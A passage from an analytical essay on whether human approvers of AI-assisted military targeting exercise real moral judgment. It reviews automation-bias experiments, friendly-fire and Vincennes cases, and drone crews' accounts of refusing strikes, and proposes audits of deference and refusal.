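The simplest remedy is a cap on decisions per hour, calculated by dividing 42 minutes (70% of an hour) by the time a proper review needs. An approver could then make four decisions an hour if each review needs ten minutes, or 28 if each needs 90 seconds. Once an approver reaches the cap, further requests must go to someone else or wait, and an unanswered request must never count as approved. The cap should apply to each approver and each hour, because a daily average would allow a rushed hour after a quiet morning.

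A minimum review time prevents the fastest rubber-stamping, but it can't make anyone think. People will learn to open a request, look at something else until the button becomes active, and then press it. The minimum works better as a way to detect possible problems. If half of an approver's decisions come within a second or two of the button becoming active, a supervisor should find out why. Giving approvers a short time to withdraw an approval before it takes effect would also help them catch some of the errors they make from habit.

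Both rules need an exception for emergencies, since soldiers under fire may die while a timer runs. The organisation should decide beforehand who can use the faster procedure and for which threats, and someone should review every use afterwards. If most approvals are handled as emergencies, the two rules no longer govern normal practice.

Rotation helps with fatigue and boredom. Mackworth's results suggest breaks or a change of task after about half an hour of pure watching. Reviewing cases is more varied than watching a clock, so people can probably keep it up for longer. The organisation can check by comparing how many planted errors they catch early and late in a shift. Handovers should come between cases where possible, because a newcomer has to learn the case. An approver who has just been through a strike should have a break before the next one.

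Sorting cases by their stakes saves the most time. Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive, 20 of them wrong, and an approver who reviewed them all would have 21 seconds for each. If a first sort picks out the 100 with the gravest or least certain consequences, the approver can spend three and a half minutes on each of those in the same total time. If those 100 include 15 of the 20 wrong proposals, errors make up 15% of what the approver sees instead of 2%, and Wolfe's results suggest that the approver will miss fewer of them.

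The other five wrong proposals are now in the group that gets little attention. This makes sorting dangerous, especially if it relies on the same records as the proposals. A school that the database lists as a barracks will then look like an easy case. People should draw random samples from the low-stakes group and review them fully. Any action that may kill someone belongs in the high-stakes group, whatever confidence the software assigns to the target.

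Someone also has to decide what the approver should do with the extra minutes. Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that allied governments should agree which judgments must remain human before these systems are fully integrated. He points to British targeting doctrine, in which the legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser answers "should we?" The policy adviser's question covers wider consequences, such as losing the trust of local people. An approval form can include a separate field for that question and require a sentence written for the particular strike. If the same sentence appears under 50 different strikes, the approver was probably not using the time to judge.

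## Testing whether the person defers to the machine

Even an approver who has ten minutes for each request can defer to the software. The fourth condition for a moral judgment, a view independent of the machine, therefore needs its own test.

### Following the machine and overruling it

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students do a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some students had a computer that warned them of most events, but not all. Those students missed about 41% of the events it didn't flag, while students without a computer missed about 3%. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, most followed it, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

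Making the machine more accurate doesn't solve this problem. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one. A more accurate machine can still be safer overall. If software errs in 2% of cases and the approver misses nine errors in ten, 1.8% of cases end wrongly. If it errs in 20% and the approver misses only three in ten, the figure is 6%, although the approver contributes almost nothing in the safer arrangement.

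In 2006 Missy Cummings described a moral reason for deferring to a machine, which she called moral buffering. A person feels less responsible for an act because a machine or interface stands between them and it. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, explains that someone who follows the software can share the blame with it, or with whoever authorised its use. People may therefore accept advice they half suspect is wrong, because doing so protects them from guilt.

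Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are standard examples of trusting a machine too much. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the software misclassified his plane as a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory board later reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust it. But deference was only part of the cause of the Tornado accident, because the Patriot crew had only about a minute to decide and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed.

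The usual example of the opposite fault is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought a fighter was diving towards them, but the ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a crew rejecting a correct output. However, the Navy's inquiry found that one crew member had reported a military code, possibly because the equipment had picked it up from an aircraft on the ground. Some of the crew may have missed the correct reading rather than seen it and overruled it.

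Always trusting the machine might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. People need to be able to tell the machine's good advice from its bad advice, and researchers have recently begun to test whether they can when making military decisions.

### How often people change their answers

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured how far people would follow a machine whose advice was worthless. They tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. Each participant directed an imaginary drone over 12 sites. At each site, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their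 confidence from 0 to 100.

A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant, who answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, when in fact its answers were random. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing real enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at anything was not a safe choice.

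When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8%, little better than chance. The online group reversed 67.3% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. When the robot agreed, hardly anyone changed their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though the robot's agreement and disagreement were both uninformative.

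The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reacted the same way to a life-sized robot in the room and to a projection of it. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Removing the face and voice from a decision-support system would therefore do little to prevent deference.

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues also let people answer before they saw any advice. The 236 cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its partly hidden wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger, with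 some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians, but the paper reports two sets of figures. Cadets switched in 14% of trials and civilians in 23% according to the summary tables, but in 6.5% and 11.6% according to the text. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The tables leave out trials without advice, but there were too few of those to account for it. The cadets' rate is 61% of the civilians' in the tables and 56% in the text, so the comparison holds, but the actual level of switching is uncertain.

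Neither set of results can be compared directly with Holbrook's, because both include trials in which the adviser agreed with the participant. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted people about half the time. If almost nobody switched when the adviser agreed with them, the tables imply that cadets gave way to about 28% of contradictions and civilians to about 46%. Both groups still gave way less often than Holbrook's participants, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

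The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. By the figures in the text, they switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it had not. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was human or an algorithm made no significant difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration. It would be if the descriptions were true, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Whoever describes a system can therefore make officers trust it more without improving it.

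In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials for both groups, but this is almost certainly too high. It counts every trial in which a participant received correct advice and didn't switch, apparently including those where their first answer was already right. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easy trials in which they received algorithmic advice, whether or not it contradicted their first answer.

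Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice. But the cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill doesn't fully explain the difference. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 26.6 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points.

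### When people trust the machine less

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested how willing serving soldiers were to act on intelligence produced by a machine. They built a close copy of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human assessments because they worried about accountability and AI's limits.

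Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when they were given more detailed information. The abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion, "contrary to widespread fears of automation bias". Shereshevsky is more cautious and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

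The result is good evidence that soldiers don't treat a machine's recommendations as especially authoritative, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. Suppose they approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes, when only half of each deserve approval. They would trust the software less than the analysts but still far too much. Their lower trust in the software may also be justified, since preferring human analysts is a bias only if the analysts are no more reliable.

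Dobos and colleagues tested something closer to the yellow boxes in Maven. They filmed actors in simulated threats and added labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial program that identifies objects on a screen. Each of 81 Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. In each 20-second clip, a stranger came into view and produced a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. The label was right in a third of the clips and wrong in another third, and the rest had no label.

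The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear footage, the cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers thought the pictures might have been too easy to interpret, so they darkened and blurred them for a second group. Accuracy fell overall, but the labels still made no detectable difference.

The study was too small to establish that labels have no effect. Only 54 cadets saw the clear footage and 27 the blurred version. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the full account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, estimates that in one blurred scenario, removing a wrong label would change the chance of a correct decision from 87% to 70%. Even that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed effects that would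 matter in a war.

The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, because half of them were wrong. The researchers had warned them that labels could be inaccurate, and many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. But relying on their own eyes did not always help. The camera had an unusual shape, and the statistical model implies that cadets would wrongly shoot a person in military clothing holding it about 68% of the time in clear footage and 80% in blurred footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets hesitated to fire, but these estimates are evidence against that. A reliable label reading "camera" could have prevented many of those shots if the cadets had believed it.

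| People tested | What they had to go on | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 US students and 423 US adults | Their memory of a symbol that had flashed past | Whether a robot agreed, at random | When it disagreed, they reversed 58% and 67% of their answers |
| 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | A partly hidden aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds | Type of adviser, claimed testing and correctness | Cadets switched about 60% as often as civilians |
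| 2,015 Israeli personnel | Intelligence about a proposed strike | Human or machine source, expected civilian harm and amount of detail | They approved fewer strikes from the machine, but more detail closed the gap |
| 81 Australian cadets | Film of the person throughout | Correct, wrong or no label, and clarity of the picture | No detectable effect of labels |

### Is it irrational to defer?

Holbrook's participants didn't know the robot's advice was random, so changing their minds was reasonable if they believed the robot was good at the task.

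Suppose a participant is 55% sure that a photograph showed enemies and believes that the robot is right 75% of the time. The robot disagrees. Either the participant is right and the robot wrong, which has a probability of 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1375, or the robot is right and the participant wrong, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.3375. The chance that the participant is right is therefore:

0.1375 ÷ (0.1375 + 0.3375) ≈ 29%

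The participant should switch, given what they believe about the robot. When there are two possible answers and advisers make their mistakes independently, the best policy is always to side with whoever is more likely to be right. If the participant knew that the robot was right only 50% of the time, the same calculation would give their own answer a 55% chance of being right, and they should keep it. Their mistake is therefore overestimating the robot's accuracy, not switching on the basis of that estimate.

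Participants in Holbrook's online study did believe the robot was better at the task than they were. They rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who rated the robot more highly relative to themselves reversed their answers more often. They could not easily have discovered their mistake, because nobody told them which answers were right and the robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 trials. An adviser who really was 75% accurate would have disagreed with a typical student almost as often, in about five.

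This defence doesn't explain everything the students did. They reported confidence of about 55 out of 100 but were right 72% of the time, so many of them probably underrated themselves as well as overrating the robot. Someone who knew they were right 72% of the time would have had almost no reason to prefer an adviser who was right 75% of the time. A student who switched because they believed the robot should also have become more confident, and been over 70% sure of the new answer. But the students who switched averaged about 48 out of 100 both before and after. Some of them seem to have adopted the robot's answer without being persuaded by it, which in a real strike would mean killing people based on a guess.

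The source of an officer's beliefs about the adviser matters. Officers can rarely test a targeting system themselves, so they have to rely on what the developer or the command reports about it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation has made the error. An officer who follows those procedures may be reasoning soundly.

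The calculation also applies only to questions with a right answer. If software identifies vehicles better than any human, an approver has good reason to accept its identifications. That accuracy doesn't help them decide whether a crew should kill the driver or wait for a patrol to arrest him. An approver can defer to the software on the facts and still make a moral judgment, but only if they recognise that identifying the vehicle doesn't settle the moral question.

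### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people deferred to a machine that contradicted them. The Israeli experiments compared people's willingness to act on information from a machine with their willingness to act on information from a human. Someone could prefer human analysts and still defer to a machine when unsure.

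The conditions differed most obviously in how much people could check for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, while the Australians could see the person and the object in their hands. In Holbrook's first experiment, the students who gave way when the robot disagreed had also been less certain to begin with, with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who stood by their answer. A crew that has watched a compound for four days resembles the Australians, while an officer looking at a box around an unfamiliar building, with many more waiting, is closer to Holbrook's participants.

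People also seem more cautious when a mistake could kill civilians. Expected civilian harm widened the gap in the Israeli study, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports that officers surveyed at two American war colleges in 2023 trusted AI more for non-lethal uses and when a human kept some control. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be better at resisting bad advice to do harm than bad advice to hold back. This offers some protection against software that mislabels civilians as enemies. It might offer less against software that wrongly reports that a house is empty, because the approver may take the report as reassurance rather than as a recommendation to kill.

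Experience with the system probably matters too. The Australian cadets quickly learned to discount a system that was wrong half the time, while Skitka's students used one that was nearly always right. Military software worth using will be closer to Skitka's, so experiments with frequent bad advice may overstate how independent people would be after six months with a good system.

No one could die in these experiments, and no commander was waiting for an answer. This could bias the results either way, because some participants may have followed the advice to save effort and others may have rejected it more freely than an officer who would have to explain the delay. Real operations provide only scattered evidence, such as the reports that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much before the strike on the school at Minab.

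These experiments also can't test moral buffering, because the decisions had no consequences and nobody had any real guilt to escape. A 2000 experiment by Skitka's group comes closer. Students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. If people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result, they may check less when they can share the blame with a machine. An armed force could test this by comparing approvals signed by one named officer with approvals issued jointly by a whole cell, with the same errors planted in both.

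### Do explanations improve judgment?

In the Israeli study, more detail closed the gap between human and machine sources, and the abstract reports that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". But if people approve more of the machine's proposals after reading an explanation, they may be judging better or may just be easier to persuade.

The way to find out is to attach explanations to both sound and flawed proposals and count approvals of each. Suppose an officer reviews 100 of each kind, with these invented results:

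| | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 |
| Explanation that improves judgment | 75 | 25 |
| Explanation that mainly raises approval | 75 | 55 |

Both explanations raise approval of sound proposals from 60 to 75, so they would appear equally good in a study that included only sound proposals. The first also helps the officer reject flawed proposals. The second leads the officer to approve 15 more flawed proposals and leaves sensitivity (d′) almost unchanged.

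Shereshevsky reports willingness to approve, which can't separate these two cases. Research on automation bias in general suggests that the kind of explanation matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which the designs that worked best made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

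The Minab school shows how an accurate explanation could mislead. If software had recommended the building because the official database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, displaying that reason would probably have made an officer more willing to approve. A recent satellite image beside the recommendation would have given the officer a chance to notice the fence around the school. An explanation of the machine's reasoning helps people find faults in that reasoning, but it does little to expose a false premise unless it also lets them check the premise.

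Removing people's reluctance also has a downside if that reluctance was preventing strikes that the law permits but doesn't require. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that fast target generation erodes restraint in war even when every target is lawful. A human-led process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while a machine could produce 50 a day. Armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral reasons and sometimes because they couldn't attack them all. A designer who adds explanations to win officers' trust may weaken their reluctance, which is one of the remaining limits, without anyone having decided to kill more people.

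### Helping people disagree when they should

The most common proposal is to have the approver judge before seeing the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing advice only when the person asks for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own participants answered before they heard from the robot, and most still deferred to it, so answering first is not enough to make most people keep their answer.

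If an organisation records approvers' answers before and after they see the software's answer, it can measure how often they change their minds and, where the truth is known, whether they changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Without the first answer, it can't distinguish an approver who agreed with the software after careful thought from one who copied it.

Judging a case before seeing the software's recommendation is harder when the software has chosen the case. An officer can't form an independent view of whether to strike a building if the request already calls it a barracks. The system can instead show the image and surroundings without the label, then reveal the label and recommendation after the officer has described what they see. For the moral question, the officer can write down the strongest reason against the action before seeing how the software ranked it. These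 steps take time, so an organisation may have to reserve them for grave or doubtful cases.

When the approver's first answer differs from the machine's, the case should be checked again, with neither answer accepted automatically. Suppose an approver is right about 80% of identifications and the software about 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases and both be wrong in only 2%. If a second person examines the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software, most errors will be checked again. The 2% figure will be too low wherever the approver and the software rely on the same old record.

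The approver should also be able to open the evidence behind a recommendation, especially the original image or report. The system can log whether approvers open this material. If they almost never do, the organisation shouldn't count access to it as a safeguard.

Systems should come with tested error rates instead of general assurances. The West Point cadets switched more readily when they read that an adviser had undergone extensive testing, a claim too vague to justify any particular amount of trust. A useful statement would give the number of errors in a test on similar targets, with separate figures for conditions that affect accuracy, such as darkness or crowded streets.

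A correct figure for overall accuracy can still mislead. Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 carry weapons. It detects 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48. It has classified about 95% of the vehicles correctly, but fewer than half of the 93 it flagged are armed. An officer who sees only flagged vehicles needs to know how many of them are likely to be armed. Someone who reads "95% accurate" will naturally assume that nearly all of them are.

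Approvers also need to know their own accuracy, so that they can compare it with the software's and judge when to defer. They can learn this in training from practice cases that reveal the right answer after they and the software have each responded. The software should be wrong in these cases about as often as it is in use. Too many mistakes would teach approvers to ignore it, as the Australian cadets did, and too few would teach them to stop checking. If the results show that the software is consistently better than the approvers at the factual check, the organisation should find another way to catch the software's factual errors instead of relying on them. The approvers could then spend their time on whether the action ought to be taken.

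## Finding out whether the person can refuse

The fifth condition for a moral judgment is that an approver who reaches their own view must be able to act on it. Military procedure formally gives many people the power to refuse, but it is harder to find out whether they can use it in practice.

### Who may stop a strike

The commander can withhold approval for a strike, and the military lawyer can advise that it would be illegal. The ground controller can withhold clearance or call off the attack. The pilot can decline to fire. The sensor operator, whose laser guides the missile, doesn't make that decision but can object to it. Imagery analysts can only report what they see.

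In March 2019 Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who studies ethics, interviewed 31 Reaper crew members and support staff. In *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, he quotes a pilot, Lieutenant Clifton, who said that controllers could clear a crew to fire "all day long" but the crew didn't have to, because it was responsible for the weapon. Another pilot, Captain Shaun, said he could tell the controller that the crew wouldn't carry out a strike if his sensor operator disliked it.

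An April 2022 New York Times article about the Reaper pilot Kevin Larson gives a much bleaker account. Crews called whoever requested a strike "the customer". The customer could be a ground commander, the CIA or a secret special operations cell, and it got what it wanted. Larson told his father about a mission in which the customer had him kill a suspected member of Al Qaeda, follow the body to the cemetery and kill everyone at the funeral. He said he was being forced to act against his moral compass.

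The two accounts overlap in time and place. Chapa interviewed crews at Shaw in South Carolina and at Creech in Nevada, where Larson had flown until 2018. Bennett Miller, an analyst at Shaw, told the Times that in late 2019 his team watched a man for a week and killed him on the customer's orders, and that the intended target's name reappeared on the list a week later. Miller said this happened twice more and that squadron leaders did nothing.

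The accounts may differ partly because Chapa and the Times spoke to different people. Chapa, a serving officer, talked to people still in the job, while the Times relied heavily on people who had left it, some of them in distress. The sources' roles also differed, since a pilot can decline to fire but an analyst can't. Both accounts could be accurate if pilots with supportive commanders could refuse and many others could not.

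A lawyer can stop a strike only if told about it beforehand. Renner's *Response to the New York Times Civilian Casualty Files* describes a process in which an operational lawyer rules on a strike and a senior officer approves it. But when American aircraft bombed a crowd at Baghuz in Syria in March 2019, the air command in Qatar didn't know the strike was coming, according to The New York Times' *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians*. An Air Force lawyer there learned of it minutes afterwards, too late to stop it. The lawyer ordered the crews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. An Army review concluded in 2022 that the strike had not broken the law of war.

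### Refusing on facts, rules or conscience

Most of the refusals crews describe were about facts. Chapa's clearest example comes from a pilot called Captain Andy. A controller under fire, with the enemy about 75 metres away, sent Andy's crew an attack briefing with the coordinates of his own troops. The crew noticed and told him that he had asked them to attack his own position.

James Klein, who flew Reapers from Creech between 2014 and 2018, told the Times about a customer who pressed him to fire on two men walking by a river in Syria. The customer thought they had weapons over their shoulders, but they were carrying fishing poles. The customer then argued that the men could still be a threat, but Klein talked him out of the strike. By that point they were arguing about whether the crew could lawfully kill two men with fishing poles.

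Factual objections are the easiest to make, since a controller doesn't want to kill the wrong people either. A crew member who refuses because of the rules can end up disputing the government's reading of the law. The Trump administration has attacked boats that it says carry drugs, and *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a ‘Moral Injury’ Risk, Experts Say* (Philipps, 2025) reports that legal experts consider these killings of unarmed civilians illegal. The American Manual for Courts-Martial presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who disobeys risks being wrong. The presumption doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

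A service member who objects on grounds of conscience has less protection, because the same manual says that conscience cannot excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. A pilot has some freedom to refuse, because a controller's clearance normally permits an attack without requiring it. But the Times reports that classified rules sometimes let the customer knowingly kill up to 20 civilians in order to kill one enemy. Under such rules, a pilot who objected to 15 expected civilian deaths might have had no rule to cite for refusing.

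It isn't always clear which kind of refusal someone has made. Clifton said he had objected to three strikes that would have been legal, and each time the controller held off. He said he was uncomfortable because he didn't have all the details, so he may have been responding to missing information rather than acting on conscience. A sensor operator, Master Sergeant Sean, described several strikes that his crew delayed because they feared for civilians, and said they later killed the target in open ground without harming anyone else. If the rules would have allowed the earlier strikes, these delays are good examples of moral judgment, because the crew looked for a better option than the one they were permitted to take.

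### Opting out of killing

Lee describes two people in the RAF's Reaper community who could no longer kill anyone, even a confirmed enemy the crew had legal authority to strike. One of them, Jake, had to choose between two men because a single weapon could not hit both. He asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live for another sixty years and have grandchildren.

These people refused on moral grounds. But someone who can no longer kill anybody will refuse every strike, whatever the facts, so their refusal is little evidence of whether any one strike is justified. An organisation needs a way for such people to leave the role, and a separate way for those who stay to object to a particular strike.

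Four of Campo's 111 interviewees, or about 4%, had opted out of a strike because they were uncomfortable with killing. Two told their leaders. The other two arranged the flying schedule to avoid likely strikes and hid the reason from colleagues and superiors. Four more disliked killing by drone but carried on out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. One interviewee said that if he didn't shoot, somebody else would have to.

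That remark also shows the limits of opting out. If another crew takes over and fires, the first person has avoided carrying out the strike but hasn't stopped it. The two who rearranged their schedules didn't even make anyone reconsider it. Their refusals fail the fifth condition, although refusing may have caused them a good deal of worry.

They had reasons for secrecy. Another of Campo's interviewees had flown with an experienced pilot who announced that he was "not a shooter". The interviewee finished the flight, refused to fly with him again and accused such people of endangering troops on the ground. About 28% of crew members said they thought differently about colleagues who had killed. Some regarded a strike as proof of competence, and one said you could tell who the "bus drivers" were because they didn't shoot.

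### What a count of refusals leaves out

In Campo's study, 22 people, about a fifth of his interviewees, described intervening when someone directed them to strike. In each case, something about the situation, the target's identity or the surroundings "did not feel right". They investigated, then recommended or demanded something other than an immediate attack. This disproves the claim that remote crews never question an order to kill, but it doesn't show how often they do so when they should.

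Campo doesn't report how many strikes these people considered, so the count can't be converted into a rate. If each of the 111 had faced ten possible strikes, 22 interventions would be about 2% of the total, and if each had faced 100, they would be 0.2%. The pace of strikes can vary that much. Klein said his squadron launched about 16 in two years before the Obama administration loosened the rules in December 2016, and struck almost daily afterwards. Campo finished his interviews before that change, so his figures may not describe the busier period. Two people from one crew could also have told him about the same strike.

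Nobody checked whether the interventions were right. Campo (2015) reports in *Distance in War* that all 22 firmly believed that following directions without question would almost certainly have caused unintended casualties. Sometimes it becomes obvious whether the crew was right, as it did with the fishing poles. In other cases, the crew may have spared a family, or let go a man who planted a bomb the next day. Finding out would require investigating both the targets that crews abandoned and those they struck.

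The count also leaves out people who had doubts and said nothing. The Times reports that a pilot in Klein's squadron attacked a suspected Islamic State fighter who was pushing a man in a wheelchair along a busy street. The missile killed one of the two men and three passers-by. Klein saw no reason for the shot, and when he later spoke to the pilot, she was in tears. Klein's account doesn't establish whether the pilot objected beforehand, and a log that recorded only refusals wouldn't either. Campo interviewed only people who had killed, so his sample also excludes anyone who had refused every strike.

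Careless counting can also overstate moral refusal. In Campo's study, 37.5% of respondents had at some time opted out of flying or of a strike mission, most commonly because they were tired from shift work. Counting all of them as moral refusals would inflate the true figure roughly tenfold.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

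One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. They made a mistake, but the panel's designers had made it an easy one to make. Similarly, the officer who approved the strike on the school at Minab would be an obvious person to blame, although the official record listed the building as a military facility.

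The opposite argument is that clear personal responsibility makes people careful. Captain Shaun once flew an unarmed surveillance plane over Afghanistan, where analysts thought they saw two people hiding a bomb in a culvert under a road. His crew repeatedly delayed the attack. When the two figures walked up to some adults, the crew could see that they were children. They had been pulling sticks from the culvert to let the water through. Shaun told Chapa that stopping a strike is even easier in a Reaper, because the weapon is his. Skitka's finding that accountable students made fewer automation errors also supports this argument.

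The two arguments are compatible. Responsibility made Shaun more willing to intervene because he also had the video and the authority to hold fire. Without those, responsibility can only make an approver afraid. For each outcome that approvers must answer for, an organisation should ask whether they could have both foreseen and prevented it. If not, the blame belongs with whoever withheld the information or the authority.

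American drone crews don't fit the crumple zone very well, because after many bad strikes nobody took the blame. The Pentagon disciplined no one for the Kabul strike. According to the Times, squadrons regarded a bad strike as the customer's problem and did little about it unless the pilot had made an error. A pilot who accurately hit the wrong person might therefore not have to answer for it.

This affects the incentive to refuse. Consider an approver who cares only about their own career and thinks there is a probability p that a strike is wrong. They will refuse if:

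p × cost of a wrong approval > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong refusal

If a wrong approval would hurt an approver's career nine times as much as a wrong refusal, an approver who considered only their career would refuse whenever p, the probability that approving the strike is wrong, was above 10%. If the ratio were reversed, they would refuse only when p was above 90%. Most people also care about the victims, but an organisation that punishes delay and never investigates bad strikes pushes its approvers towards consent.

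### Signs that refusal is real

The organisation should first have a formal way to refuse and record each refusal. The record should state whether the objection concerned facts, rules or conscience, who answered it, and what happened next. If the request goes to a second approver, it should include the first approver's objection. Otherwise the requester can keep asking until someone agrees. If the objection concerned facts, someone should get new evidence before anyone else approves the request. If it concerned conscience, a more senior person should have to give written reasons for going ahead.

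People also need to be able to refuse the job before they face a particular case. The colonel in charge of training Reaper crews told Campo that he warned trainees they were going to kill and offered them the chance to opt out. That offer should stay open, because few trainees can know how they will feel after their first strike.

A refusal made in good faith should not harm a person's career, even if it turns out to be mistaken. Crews often told Chapa that their commanders would support a pilot who held back, though not everyone said so. Other evidence is less reassuring. Klein told the Times that he eventually stopped carrying out strikes. The Air Force gave him work away from combat, and he retired in 2020. Campo learned that one wing had taken ten people off flying duties in four years because they were averse to killing. Such a transfer can be humane, but colleagues may see it as a punishment.

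People who complain after a strike can also face retaliation. Gene Tate worked on the Pentagon inspector general's inquiry into Baghuz, and Progressive Hub's *Report Breathtaking Cover Up of US Airstrike That Killed Syrian Civilians* repeats his statement to the Times that he was forced out after criticising the lack of action. Representatives of more than a dozen drone veterans wrote in Common Dreams (2022) that their clients had suffered lasting consequences for speaking publicly. They are advocates, and going public is different from declining to fire, but crews who hear such stories may reasonably wonder what would happen to them if they objected. An organisation can check whether people suffer for refusing by comparing their later promotions, assignments and performance reviews with those of similar colleagues. It should also survey approvers anonymously about unspoken doubts, since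 some will hide their refusals as Campo's two interviewees did.

Finally, there should be recent examples of refusals that worked. An auditor can ask several approvers separately to describe the last refusal they know of, including whether the action stopped and what happened to the person who refused. If nobody can think of one, the proposals may all have been good, or people may be afraid to refuse. A drill can help tell which. Someone playing the customer requests a strike on a target that the crew can see is wrong. If the crew objects, the customer insists that the target is still a threat and that time is running out. The customer should outrank the pilot, because a crew that can refuse an equal may still give way to a superior.

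## Reading moral injury as evidence

People who cannot stop an action they believe is wrong may suffer for it long afterwards. Campo treats such suffering as a sign of conscience, and cites the philosopher Nancy Sherman's view that a soldier's guilt often reflects feeling morally accountable for using lethal force. If that is right, an organisation could learn whether its approvers exercise moral judgment by counting how many of them the work has hurt. This would be convenient, because psychologists have often surveyed drone crews' mental health but have rarely tested their decisions.

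### What moral injury is

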